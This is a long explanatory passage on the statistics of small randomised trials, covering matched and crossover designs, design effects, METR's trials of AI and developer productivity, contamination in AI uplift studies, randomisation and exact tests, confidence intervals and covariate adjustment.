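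Matching reduces the standard error the most. Suppose the sleep researchers could pair people who would sleep equally long after the leaflet (1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on) and toss a coin within each pair. The standard error over the 32 possible assignments would be 0.35 hours, compared with 0.98 for the plain draw. In practice, researchers would have to match people on how long they slept before the trial, which predicts later sleep imperfectly, so the reduction would be smaller.

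The sleep researchers benefit from pairing only if their analysis uses the pairs. If they ignored the pairs and applied the formula for two separate groups, they would still calculate a standard error of about one hour, three times the true one. Strata and minimisation create the same problem. *Stratified randomisation* (Kahan and Morris, 2011) shows that balancing makes the outcomes of the two groups correlate, whereas the usual formula assumes that they are independent. Researchers who don't adjust for the balanced characteristics lose power and get intervals that are too wide. *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials* cites a review in which 63% of trials used strata, but only 26% of those properly accounted for them in the main analysis. Including the characteristics as covariates is usually enough, though *Adjusting for multiple prognostic factors in the analysis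 of randomised trials* found exceptions when the characteristics strongly modify each other's influence on the outcome.

Pairing has disadvantages in very small trials. Five pairs give five differences to analyse instead of ten outcomes, so a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the estimate rather than 2.31. Pairing therefore narrows the interval only if outcomes within pairs correlate at more than roughly 0.3. Five pairs also cannot give a significant result at the 5% level in a two-sided randomisation test, because even the most extreme result has a p-value of 2/32, or 0.06. A sixth pair lowers the minimum to 0.03.

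### Giving each person both treatments

Researchers comparing two sleeping pills could give each person one pill for two weeks and the other for the next two, with a gap in between for the first to wear off. If a person's results in the two periods correlate at 0.5, ten people in such a crossover provide as much information as forty people split into two groups that each take one pill. Testing everyone on both pills doubles the information, and comparing each person's two results with each other doubles it again.

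A crossover wouldn't work for the sleep course, because people can't unlearn it before they get the leaflet. Uplift trials have a similar difficulty. A student who has planned a laboratory procedure with an AI model will remember the plan when she tries again without it. Giving her a different task each time helps, but she may have picked up general skills from the model.

In a single-patient trial, a doctor gives one patient both pills over several cycles to find out which suits her better. As with pairs, the trial needs at least six cycles to produce a significant result in a randomisation test. If many patients have such trials, researchers can estimate the average effect and also how much it varies from patient to patient, which ordinary trials can't show. For estimating the average effect in patients generally, though, the number of patients matters more than the number of cycles.

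### Why 246 tasks can be worth 63

If the ten insomniacs each record their sleep for seven nights, the trial has 70 measurements but still ten units. A bad sleeper tends to sleep badly every night, so her seventh night adds little information beyond the first six. Treating the nights as 70 independent observations would make the standard error too small and the result look more certain than it is.

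To see by how much, suppose one person provides $m$ measurements, each with variance σ², and any two of them correlate at ρ (the *intraclass correlation*). The variance of their average is

$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Independent measurements would give σ²/m. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of measurements by it gives the number of independent measurements that would provide the same information.

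Suppose 16 programmers complete 246 tasks, about 15.4 each, and each programmer is randomly assigned to work either always with AI or always without it. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 14.4 × 0.2, or about 3.9, so the 246 tasks provide about as much information as 63 independent ones. Treating all 246 as independent would make the standard error about half as large as it should be. If AI had no effect, about a third of studies analysed this way would still find a statistically significant effect.

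Doubling the number of tasks per programmer raises the equivalent number of independent observations only from 63 to 71, and no number of tasks can raise it above 16/0.2, or 80. Doubling the number of programmers raises it from 63 to 127. The same applies to a safety test in which each trained model answers a thousand questions, because the training runs are the units.

If each task is randomly assigned instead of each programmer, every programmer does some tasks with AI and some without. A fast programmer then shortens the average time in both conditions, so her speed cancels out of the comparison. The 246 tasks now provide as much information as one task from each of about 308 people (246/(1 − 0.2)), nearly five times as much as with assignment by person.

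This calculation assumes that AI has the same effect on everyone. If it doesn't, the trial can still measure the average effect on these 16 people precisely, but its estimate for programmers in general will be less precise. Suppose the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then the average effect on 16 randomly chosen programmers typically differs from the average for all programmers by 20/√16, or 5 percentage points, even if each of the 16 completes a thousand tasks. If the 16 are volunteers, they may also differ systematically from other programmers, which standard errors don't account for.

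### METR's first developer trial

These numbers come from a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 software developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The researchers initially randomised in blocks to increase power, but stopped after 25 tasks because the developers' lists were too short.

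When the coin flip assigned a task to the AI-allowed group, the developer could use any AI tool or none. The trial therefore estimated the effect of permission to use AI. In 16% of the AI-allowed tasks whose screen recordings the researchers analysed, the developer never prompted a model. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models when the trial ran from February to June 2025. In total, developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

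Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers reported their own times and knew when they were using AI, so bias is possible, but times taken from the screen recordings gave a similar result.

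The raw averages showed an even larger slowdown, of 34%. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were somewhat harder. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. The researchers corrected for this with a regression,

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI} + \delta \log F + \varepsilon,$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the coin allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, and $F$ is the developer's forecast without AI. The forecasts can't introduce bias, because developers made them before the coin toss. The percentage change in time is $e^{\beta} - 1$. For the 95% interval, the researchers took the estimate of β plus or minus 1.96 standard errors and converted both ends to percentages. The interval runs from 2% to 39%, which implies an estimate of about 0.174 and a standard error of about 0.079.

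They calculated the standard error with a method called HC3, which lets some tasks vary more than others but treats the tasks as independent after accounting for the forecast. Becker and colleagues defend treating the 246 tasks as separate units because they randomised tasks, not developers, and because the developers weren't a random sample of any population. That argument is sound for a claim about these 16 people. As the researchers acknowledge, treating them as a sample of developers requires grouping the tasks by developer. Grouping the tasks this way gave similar intervals. A bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many samples redrawn from the data (here first developers and then their tasks), gave a somewhat wider one. The main interval starts at only 2%, so it wouldn't take much widening to include zero. The evidence that AI slowed these developers on these tasks is moderately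 strong, but the evidence about other developers is weaker.

Becker and colleagues are careful not to generalise the result too far. They looked at 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five, including that the developers knew their projects very well and that the AI's code was unreliable (developers accepted less than 44% of it). The first would not apply in the same way to a beginner, nor the second to a better model.

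### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second study in August 2025, with newer AI tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
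| 10 of them in the second study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI now saves time, but both intervals include zero. METR was more worried about which developers and tasks were in the study than about chance error. Many developers had become so used to AI that they didn't want to do half their work without it, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

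If developers withhold some tasks before the coin toss, the study's result applies only to the tasks they submit. Suppose every task takes two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for half the tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 25%. If developers withhold all the tasks for which AI helps, the study finds no saving. This is correct for the tasks they submitted, because those were still assigned at random, but wrong for their work as a whole.

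Tasks abandoned after the coin toss are worse, because they bias the comparison itself. Suppose AI makes no difference to any task, and half the tasks take one hour and half take three. The average should be two hours with or without AI. If developers give up half of the three-hour tasks when they can't use AI, the average without AI falls to 1 hour 40 minutes. AI then appears to make tasks take 20% longer, although its true effect is zero for any set of these tasks.

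The second study had both problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed AI, and one finished none of those tasks. In the first study, developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, and deliberately dropped another 24, most often because they proved too hard. Becker and colleagues found a 21% slowdown among developers who completed everything, which suggests that the missing tasks did not cause the result. But those developers were also a selected group, so the check is not conclusive.

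METR judged that abandoned tasks were a less severe problem in the second study than withheld tasks and absent developers. It concluded that AI probably saves more time than the estimates suggest. That seems plausible, though it relies on developers' own expectations of how much time AI would save, which were badly wrong in the first study. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) found a time saving of 12% on tasks for which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. This fits METR's explanation, but TFD doesn't report how uncertain the two figures are.

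The outcome was also hard to measure, because some developers did something else while AI agents worked on a task unattended, and they found it hard to say how long that task had taken.

METR is considering several changes for future studies. Developers might submit all their tasks and finish them if experiments were shorter and paid more. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop them from choosing, but would make the study less realistic. Assigning whole developers to work with or without AI would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks. But METR expects that even more developers would then refuse to take part and that the study would lose power. With ρ at 0.2 again, 800 tasks from 57 people would be equivalent to about 220 independent tasks instead of 1,000.

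### Control groups that use AI and models that change

Patients in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but the control group in an uplift trial may need only a phone to use AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running studies of how AI affects human performance. The researchers described two problems that can reduce the difference between the groups. Members of the control group may use AI against the rules (contamination), or they may learn from people in the AI group, for example by sharing strategies in class (spillover).

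If people in the control group secretly use AI, they dilute the measured effect, just as people who quit the sleep course did. If 30% of the control group benefit as much as the AI group, the trial needs about twice as many people. A company that wants to show its model is harmless could mistake the smaller effect for evidence that it is. The problem was small in METR's first trial. Researchers analysed 54 recordings of tasks that were meant to be done without AI, and developers had used it in only 3.

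The rules can also be unclear. METR allowed search engines in both conditions, though some search engines use AI to produce answers. Paskov and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which tools the control group has and choose those tools to fit the decision the study should inform.

To keep the groups apart, their interviewees suggest lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI websites, scheduling the groups at different times and designing payments to reward compliance. They also suggest monitoring the control group and removing people who break the rules, or offering an amnesty after the study so that participants can admit to using AI and the researchers can exclude their data. Excluding people after assignment causes the same problem as abandoned tasks. If struggling participants are more likely to cheat, removing them makes the control group look more capable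 and the effect of AI look smaller. It is safer to analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to and use the admissions to estimate how many people in the control group used AI.

Spillover can also be a reason to assign whole classes instead of individual students, which sharply reduces the number of units. Thirty students in six classes give only 20 ways to choose three classes for the AI group, so a two-sided randomisation test can't produce a p-value below 0.10. Balancing the groups on characteristics such as earlier grades doesn't increase the number of classes, but it helps most when there are few, according to *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, because large chance imbalances are then more likely.

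The treatment may change during a study, especially a long one. One interviewee was planning a cybersecurity experiment with a model that could run code and install tools. The provider then updated the model, which began to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at the same time, the comparison with the control group can remain valid, but it measures the average effect of a changing system. If some participants have the old version while others have the new one, the AI group no longer receives a single treatment.

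As their main remedy, Paskov and colleagues propose that AI companies guarantee researchers a fixed, identifiable version of a model for the length of a study, through a secure system if necessary. Researchers can't arrange this without the company's cooperation, but they can record the version used in each session where the provider discloses it, keep the study short, and run both groups at the same time so that an update doesn't coincide with a change in who is taking part.

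## Testing and estimating a difference with a few participants per group

At the end of the sleep trial, the researchers want to know whether chance alone could explain the difference between the two groups' results, and how large the true effect might be. With five people per group, the choice of method can change the conclusion, whereas most standard methods would give nearly the same answers in a trial with thousands of people.

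### The randomisation test by hand

The randomisation test of the sleep trial gave a p-value of 44/252, or 0.17. The test needs no assumption about how sleep varies between people, and with only ten people a reader can count by hand the assignments that give a gap as large as the observed one. The ten observed values are 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 9 hours.

The course group averaged two hours more than the leaflet group. The ten values add up to 56, so a gap of at least two hours in favour of the course requires five values that add up to 33 or more. There are few ways to get there:

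- the 9 and all four 7s (1 way)
- the 9, three of the four 7s and any one of the five smaller values (4 × 5 = 20 ways)
- the four 7s and the 5 (1 way)

That makes 22 ways. Swapping the two groups in each of these gives an equally large gap in favour of the leaflet, so the total is 44 of the 252 possible assignments.

The number of possible assignments limits how small the p-value can get. Even if everyone in one group sleeps longer than everyone in the other, both the actual assignment and the one with the groups swapped count toward the p-value, so it can't be smaller than two divided by the number of possible assignments.

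| People per group | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

With three units per group, the test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however well the treatment works. This applies, for example, to a lab that trains three models with an extra safety stage and three without. A study needs at least six units per group to reach the threshold of 0.005 that Kelly and colleagues set for new claims about AI.

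Larger trials have too many possible assignments to list. Thirty students can be split into two groups of 15 in about 155 million ways, so a computer draws a random sample of these splits. Vanhove uses 19,999 random assignments and adds the actual one to the count, which keeps the p-value valid.

In a very small trial, leaving out the actual assignment can change how often a randomisation test finds a significant effect. ouR data generation's *Consider a permutation test for a small pilot study*, a statistician's blog post, simulates a useless programme against Covid-19 in eight nursing homes, four of which adopt it. A Poisson regression, a common model for counts, found a significant effect in 61.5% of the simulated trials, because infections varied between homes far more than the model allows. The randomisation test found one in 5.4%, but the code counts only assignments with a gap strictly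 larger than the observed one. If it also counted the actual assignment, the rate would be about 2.9%, because only the most extreme of the 35 mirror-image pairs of assignments would be significant.

### Randomisation tests and permutation tests

Many researchers call this procedure a permutation test, but Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, distinguish permutation tests from randomisation tests. A permutation test compares random samples from populations, such as the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen, and assumes that the two populations are identical if the hypothesis is true. A randomisation test relies on the researchers' own random assignment, so it works even for ten volunteers who aren't a random sample from a larger population.

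The arithmetic is the same for a simple random draw. In other designs, the computer has to repeat the method of random assignment that the researchers used. With five matched pairs, for example, it should count 32 possible assignments instead of 252.

Researchers can also choose a design with more possible assignments. With eight people, tossing a coin for each person gives 256 assignments, compared with 70 for two groups of four. Hemerik and Goeman simulated a large effect in eight people, using one-sided tests and excluding the two assignments that put everyone in the same group. At a threshold of 0.01, coin tossing had 70% power, while equal groups had none because their smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. At 0.05, equal groups had more power, 97% compared with 93%. Coin tossing is therefore worth considering only when the threshold is very strict, and researchers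 have to choose it before the trial.

### Is "no effect on anyone" worth testing?

The randomisation test addresses the *sharp null hypothesis*, that the treatment changes nobody's outcome. Neyman dismissed this hypothesis in 1935 as "uninteresting and academic". Critics since then, including Andrew Gelman, have argued that a treatment nearly always affects somebody, so rejecting the hypothesis teaches us little. A clinic wants to know whether the course helps on average. The course could help some people and harm others equally, so the sharp null hypothesis can be false even when the average effect is zero.

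Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, reply that many one-sided randomisation tests also reject a more interesting hypothesis, that the treatment benefits nobody, even if its effects differ from person to person. The method can also estimate how many people the treatment affected. Caughey and colleagues reanalysed a study of chromosome damage in 20 people exposed to benzene and 20 similar people who weren't. Treating exposure as if it were random, they concluded with 90% confidence that benzene would harm at least 15 of the 40.

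This still doesn't cover the average effect. For yes-or-no outcomes, Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, prove that the ordinary test is also valid for the hypothesis of no average effect if the groups are equal in size, however small they are. For unequal groups, they prove only that doubling the one-sided p-value is safe.

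Measured outcomes have no such guarantee. In a counterexample by Sudijono and colleagues, a treatment raises the outcome by half a point for two people, lowers it by half a point for two others and does nothing for the remaining two, so its average effect is zero. In 2 of the 20 ways to assign three of the six people to treatment, all three treated people score half a point and all three controls score zero. No other division of those six scores gives as large a gap, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20 and the test rejects at the 5% level. The test therefore gives a false positive in 10% of trials, twice the intended rate.

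Wu and Ding (2018), in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, recommend dividing the difference between the groups by its estimated standard error, both for the actual assignment and for each alternative. The test then remains exact for the sharp null hypothesis and, in large samples, also controls false positives for the average effect. That is a good reason to use this version, but the large-sample guarantee doesn't help much in a trial of ten people. A significant result in a trial that small is strong evidence that the treatment affected at least one participant. Concluding that it helps on average requires further support, such as a plausible argument that it rarely does harm.

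### Yes-or-no outcomes

Suppose the sleep researchers had recorded only whether each person recovered, and four of the five people on the course did, compared with one of the five who got the leaflet. If the course affected nobody, the same five people would have recovered however the groups were drawn. At least four of them end up in the course group in 26 of the 252 possible assignments (25 ways to get exactly four and one way to get all five). Another 26 assignments favour the leaflet at least as strongly, so the two-sided p-value is 52/252, or 0.21. This calculation is *Fisher's exact test*, the randomisation test applied to a yes-or-no outcome.

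With five people per group, even a difference of 80% against 20% is far from significant. Only three kinds of result have a p-value below 0.05: five recoveries against none, five against one, and four against none.

Fisher's test is conservative, meaning that it produces fewer false positives than the threshold allows. This happens because few different results are possible. When five of ten people recover, the p-value can be 0.008 or 0.21 but nothing in between, so rejecting at 0.05 is the same as rejecting at 0.008. Over all possible numbers of recoveries, a useless treatment produces a significant result in at most 2.1% of trials of this size. This strictness also reduces the test's power.

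Three alternatives recover some of that power:

- The *mid-p* version counts only half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of anything more extreme. For four against one, the p-value falls to 27/252, or 0.11.
- *Barnard's test* no longer treats the total number of recoveries as fixed. It assumes that everyone has the same chance of recovery and calculates how often a difference at least as extreme as the observed one would occur. Since nobody knows that chance, the test tries every value from 0 to 100% and reports the largest probability. Here the largest comes at 50%, and the p-value is again 0.11.
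- *Boschloo's test* works like Barnard's but uses Fisher's p-value to decide which results are more extreme. In this example it gives the same answer.

With five people per group, none of these makes any additional result significant at the 5% level. They help more in slightly larger trials. If the true recovery rates are 80% and 20%, a trial with ten people per group has 64% power with Fisher's test and 81% with the mid-p or Boschloo's test. The highest possible false positive rate rises from 1.3% to 4.2%, which is still below 5%.

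Those rates assume that people recover independently and with the same probability, which random assignment alone doesn't guarantee. If four of 20 people would recover on either treatment and the other 16 on neither, random assignment puts all four in the same group 8.7% of the time. That result is significant under the mid-p test and Boschloo's test, but not under Fisher's. Researchers who want to rely only on random assignment should therefore use Fisher's test, despite its lower power.

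Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, find that no method has every desirable property. They recommend Fisher's test for quick calculations, a test related to Boschloo's for more power, and the mid-p method if a strict guarantee against false positives isn't vital. Tests on so few people can also behave oddly. In one of their examples, five successes out of nine against seven out of seven gives a p-value of 0.0496 with one common exact test, but adding one more person to the second group makes the result non-significant whether that person succeeds or fails.

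Fisher's test remains popular. Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025), in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, searched the American trial registry and found it in 25 to 30% of comparisons of two groups on yes-or-no or categorical outcomes. Half the trials that used it had more than 128 participants. They propose using a computer to construct the test with the highest average power for a given sample size, with gains of up to 35% over Fisher's. For trials of more than roughly 300 participants, which are too large for that calculation, they prefer the mid-p.

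### Measured outcomes and the t-test

For outcomes such as hours slept, most researchers use a t-test, which divides the difference between the groups by its estimated standard error. In the sleep trial, this gives 2.0/1.19, or 1.68.

In a large trial, a result is significant if this ratio is above 1.96. The threshold is higher in a small trial because researchers estimate the standard error from the same few people, and the estimate may be too small by chance. Ten people and two estimated group averages leave eight independent pieces of information about the spread (the *degrees of freedom*), which raises the threshold to 2.31 and makes the 95% interval 18% wider. Researchers who use 1.96 get false positives in 8.6% of trials instead of 5%, and in 12% with three people per group. In the sleep trial, they would report an interval from −0.3 to 4.3 hours instead of −0.7 to 4.7, and a p-value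 of 0.09 instead of 0.13.

Student's original t-test assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. *Welch's t-test* allows different spreads. When the groups are the same size, the two tests produce the same ratio, and Welch's only reduces the degrees of freedom somewhat. In the sleep trial, they fall from 8 to 7.1, which gives a p-value of 0.14.

Unequal spreads cause larger errors when the groups also differ in size. Suppose 5 of 20 students in a trial get an AI model, and the standard deviation of scores is three points with the model and one point without it. The true standard error of the difference is 1.37 points, but Student's formula gives about 0.86 because it gives more weight to the spread in the larger group. The test therefore finds far too many effects. If the larger group had the wider spread, the formula would overestimate the standard error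 and the test would miss real effects. Welch's test corrects for both problems, though its estimate of the spread among five students is still rough. A sensible plan is to make the groups equal and use Welch's test anyway.

The t-test usually agrees closely with the randomisation test, even when outcomes don't follow a bell curve. In Vanhove's invented trial of 27 people, the p-values were 0.10 and 0.12. He also reanalysed an experiment in Brasília where 114 participants imagined seeing a man roll dice and guessed how many times he had already rolled them. A few guesses were enormous, so the standard deviation in one group was 71 although the median was only 5. Both tests still gave a p-value of 0.17.

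A test can have the right false positive rate and still miss a real effect. Extreme values increase the standard error, often by a larger factor than they increase the difference. If someone had mistyped the longest sleeper's 9 hours as 19, the difference in the sleep trial would double to 4.0 hours, yet the t-test's p-value would rise from 0.13 to 0.19.

A *rank test* replaces each value with its position in the combined order, so 9 and 19 hours count the same. In the sleep trial, it gives 44/252 again, with or without the typing error. In the Brasília data, the rank test gave a p-value of about 0.05, against 0.17 for the difference in means. Researchers who run both tests and report the smaller p-value raise their false positive rate, so the plan has to name one. A rank test checks whether people in one group tend to score higher than people in the other, so a clinic that wants to know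 the average number of hours gained needs the means. The rank test has the same minimum p-values as the randomisation test, so switching to it doesn't make three people per group enough.

The t-test can reach significance with three participants per group, but only because it assumes that the outcome follows a bell curve. Six values are too few to check that assumption, so researchers need evidence from earlier, larger studies of the same outcome.

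### The bootstrap

In a *bootstrap*, a computer repeatedly draws new groups from the observed ones, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The spread of the resulting differences estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them forms an interval. Researchers often use the bootstrap for small samples because it doesn't require the data to follow a bell curve, but the observed values must still represent everyone the sample came from, and five people are too few for that.

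The bootstrap also understates the spread, because it measures distances from the sample average, which are smaller on average than distances from the true one. The t-test corrects for this by dividing by four instead of five when it calculates the variance in a group of five. The simple bootstrap doesn't, so its standard error in the sleep trial is 1.07 hours instead of 1.19. It also ignores the uncertainty in the standard error, which the t-test allows for by using a multiplier of 2.31. Together, these problems mean that for outcomes that follow a bell curve, a "95%" bootstrap interval for two groups of five contains the true value only about 88% of the time. More resamples don't help, because they only repeat the same ten values. More elaborate bootstraps reduce the problem, but the t-interval is the better choice for groups of five.

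### Intervals for a difference

A randomisation test can also produce a confidence interval. To test whether the course adds exactly one hour for everyone, the researchers subtract one hour from each value in the course group and repeat the test. They do this for many possible effects and keep every effect with a p-value above 0.05. In the sleep trial, the resulting interval runs from −1.0 to 4.5 hours. The p-value is 16/252, or 0.06, for an effect of −1.0 and drops to 6/252, or 0.02, for effects just below it.

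The t-interval is similar, from −0.7 to 4.7 hours. The inverted test assumes that the course has the same effect on everyone. Caughey and colleagues show that a one-sided version doesn't need this assumption if readers interpret its result as a limit on the largest individual effect. With three people per group, the two-sided test can't reject any effect size at the 5% level, so the 95% interval includes every possible value.

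The textbook 95% interval for a difference between two proportions is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With recovery rates of 80% and 20% in groups of five, it runs from 10 to 110 percentage points, though a difference can't exceed 100. It also excludes zero, even though Fisher's p-value is 0.21. When a treatment has no effect, this interval can exclude zero in up to 11% of trials of this size.

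The statistician Robert Newcombe published a better method in 1998. It starts with a separate interval for each group's proportion, calculated by a method known as Wilson's, which never goes below 0 or above 100%. For four out of five, this interval is 38% to 96%, and for one out of five it is 4% to 62%. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the observed proportions and $l$ and $u$ the lower and upper ends of their intervals, the limits for the difference are

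$$(p_1-p_2) - \sqrt{(p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-p_2)^2}$$

and

$$(p_1-p_2) + \sqrt{(u_1-p_1)^2+(p_2-l_2)^2}.$$

In this example, the limits of Newcombe's interval are −0.03 and 83 percentage points. The method is still an approximation, and with five people per group its interval wrongly excludes zero in up to 6.2% of trials.

An interval that only just includes zero seems inconsistent with a p-value of 0.21, but this can happen because the two come from different methods, one of them deliberately cautious. Software can produce the same mismatch without warning. Fay and Hunsberger point out that the standard commands for Fisher's test in R and SAS, two widely used statistics programs, calculate the p-value by one method and the interval by another. Researchers should name both methods in the plan, so that they can't choose the more convenient one afterwards.

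The interval is usually more informative than the p-value in a small trial. Imagine a second sleep trial with thousands of participants, in which the course adds three minutes and the interval runs from −1 to 7 minutes. Its p-value is about 0.14, nearly the same as in the trial of ten. But the large trial shows that the course is practically useless, whereas the small one is compatible with an extra four hours a night or with a slight loss. Someone who sees only the two p-values would treat the trials alike. (Bayesian intervals can be narrower, because they also use information from outside the trial.)

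### Baseline differences

Many trial reports include a table of the participants' characteristics before treatment, with a p-value for each difference between the groups. Harrer and colleagues advise against these tests, because any difference between properly randomised groups is due to chance. A test could at most raise a suspicion that someone tampered with the assignment, and checking the randomisation records is a better way to find out.

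The p-values can also mislead, because they measure neither the size of a difference nor how well the characteristic predicts the outcome. Suppose the sleep researchers had measured everyone's sleep before the draw and found the course group's head start of 0.8 hours. A t-test on the baseline values would have given a p-value of 0.43, so they might have declared the groups comparable and ignored the imbalance. In a trial of thousands, a gap of a few minutes could be significant without affecting the result.

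Adjusting only for characteristics that differ significantly between the groups is no solution, because the choice of analysis then depends on the data. It also leaves out strong predictors that happen to be balanced, even though adjusting for them removves variation between people and makes the estimate more precise.

### Adjusting for one or two predictors

The sleep trial shows how much a good predictor can help. Suppose again that the researchers measured sleep before the draw and that the leaflet changed nothing, so the baseline values equal the "hours after leaflet" in the original table. They fit the regression

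$$Y = \alpha + \beta\,T + \gamma X + \varepsilon,$$

where $Y$ is hours slept in the final week, $T$ is 1 for the course and 0 for the leaflet, and $X$ is hours slept before the trial. The coefficient γ comes out at 1.20. The course group started 0.8 hours ahead, so the adjustment subtracts 1.20 × 0.8 hours from the raw difference of 2.0 and leaves 1.04, close to the true effect of 1.0. The standard error falls from 1.19 to 0.36 hours, the interval narrows to 0.2 to 1.9 hours, and the p-value drops to 0.02.

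The researchers can get a similar result without assuming a bell curve. They predict each person's sleep from the baseline, ignoring the groups, and then apply the randomisation test to the prediction errors. Of the 252 possible assignments, 4 give a gap at least as large as the actual one, so the p-value is 0.016, compared with 0.17 without the baseline measurement.

Real baselines don't predict this well. In a reasonably large trial, adjusting for a predictor that has a correlation of ρ with the outcome multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance by about half, as doubling the number of participants would. Some researchers instead analyse the change from baseline, which multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ). With a correlation below 0.5, this gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the baseline.

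In a small trial, adjusting for a predictor can also widen the interval, because the researchers have to estimate another coefficient from the same few people and the threshold for significance goes up. The table shows how much of the variation in outcomes the predictors must explain together before adjustment narrows the interval on average. The figures are for groups of equal size and predictors that follow a bell curve.

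| Predictors | Ten people in total | Thirty people in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 4% |
| 2 | 37% | 8% |
| 3 | 54% | 12% |
| 5 | 85% | 20% |

With ten people, the researchers should adjust for no predictors or for one strong one, usually the outcome measured before treatment. With thirty, they can adjust for two or three. In an uplift trial, a natural choice would be the score on a short test of the same skill, taken before randomisation. Adding predictors such as age and sex out of habit is likely to make the estimate from a very small trial less precise.

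FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) gives similar advice, though it isn't binding. An unadjusted main analysis is acceptable, but adjustment generally narrows the interval and increases power. It advises companies to choose the predictors they expect to be most strongly associated with the outcome, and to describe the method in detail before anyone sees results by group. Predictors that are closely related to each other, such as body weight and body mass index, add less than unrelated ones. FDA sets no maximum number of predictors, but says the method is best understood when there are few relative to the sample size, and asks companies that want to use more to discuss their plans with the agency. It also permits randomisation tests with adjustment.

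According to FDA guidance, a linear regression gives a valid estimate of the average effect even if the true relationship isn't a straight line. This result rests on large-sample theory, so it is less reassuring for a trial of ten people. The guidance also repeats E9's warning against adjusting for anything measured after randomisation, because the treatment may have affected it. In an uplift trial, that rules out adjusting for the time each student spent on the task.

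When an outcome is yes-or-no, adjusting an odds ratio changes what it measures. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. In FDA's hypothetical example, a drug raises the success rate from 33.3% to 80% in one half of the patients and from 4% to 25% in the other. The odds ratio is 8.0 in each half but 4.8 in all patients combined, although nothing is wrong with the trial. The plan should state which of the two ratios the researchers want to estimate. The difference in success rates avoids this problem because the overall difference is the average of the differences in the two halves.

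### Which method to use

The recommendations below assume groups of equal size and a plain draw.

| Outcome and group size | Test | Interval for the difference | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, 3 per group | t-test, if earlier studies support a bell curve | t-interval (2.78 standard errors either side) | Everything depends on the bell curve; a randomisation test can't reach 0.05 |
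| Measured, 4 to 10 per group | Randomisation test on the difference divided by its standard error | Welch's t-interval, or an inverted randomisation test | A single extreme value can hide a real effect |
| Measured, more than 10 per group | Welch's t-test, or the same randomisation test | Welch's t-interval | Several extreme values lower the power |
| Measured with extreme values, or ordered categories, 4 or more per group | Rank test, named in the plan | Inverted rank test for measured outcomes | It doesn't estimate the difference in means |
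| Measured, with one strong baseline predictor, 5 or more per group | Regression, or a randomisation test on the prediction errors | Interval from the regression | Too many predictors, or predictors chosen after seeing the data |
| Yes or no, about 5 per group | Fisher's exact test | Newcombe's | Only near-total differences are significant |
| Yes or no, 10 or more per group | Boschloo's test or the mid-p; Fisher's to rely only on the draw | Newcombe's | The test and the interval can disagree near the threshold |

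## Adding outside information with Bayesian analysis

The tests and intervals described so far use only data from the trial. With ten people per group, they leave a wide range of possible effects, including some that nobody familiar with the treatment would believe. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with what researchers knew beforehand and gives a probability for each possible effect.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

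FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) defines the parts of the calculation. The *prior* is a probability distribution for the effect before the study. The *likelihood* is how probable the observed result would be for each possible true effect. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the *posterior*, the distribution for the effect after the study.

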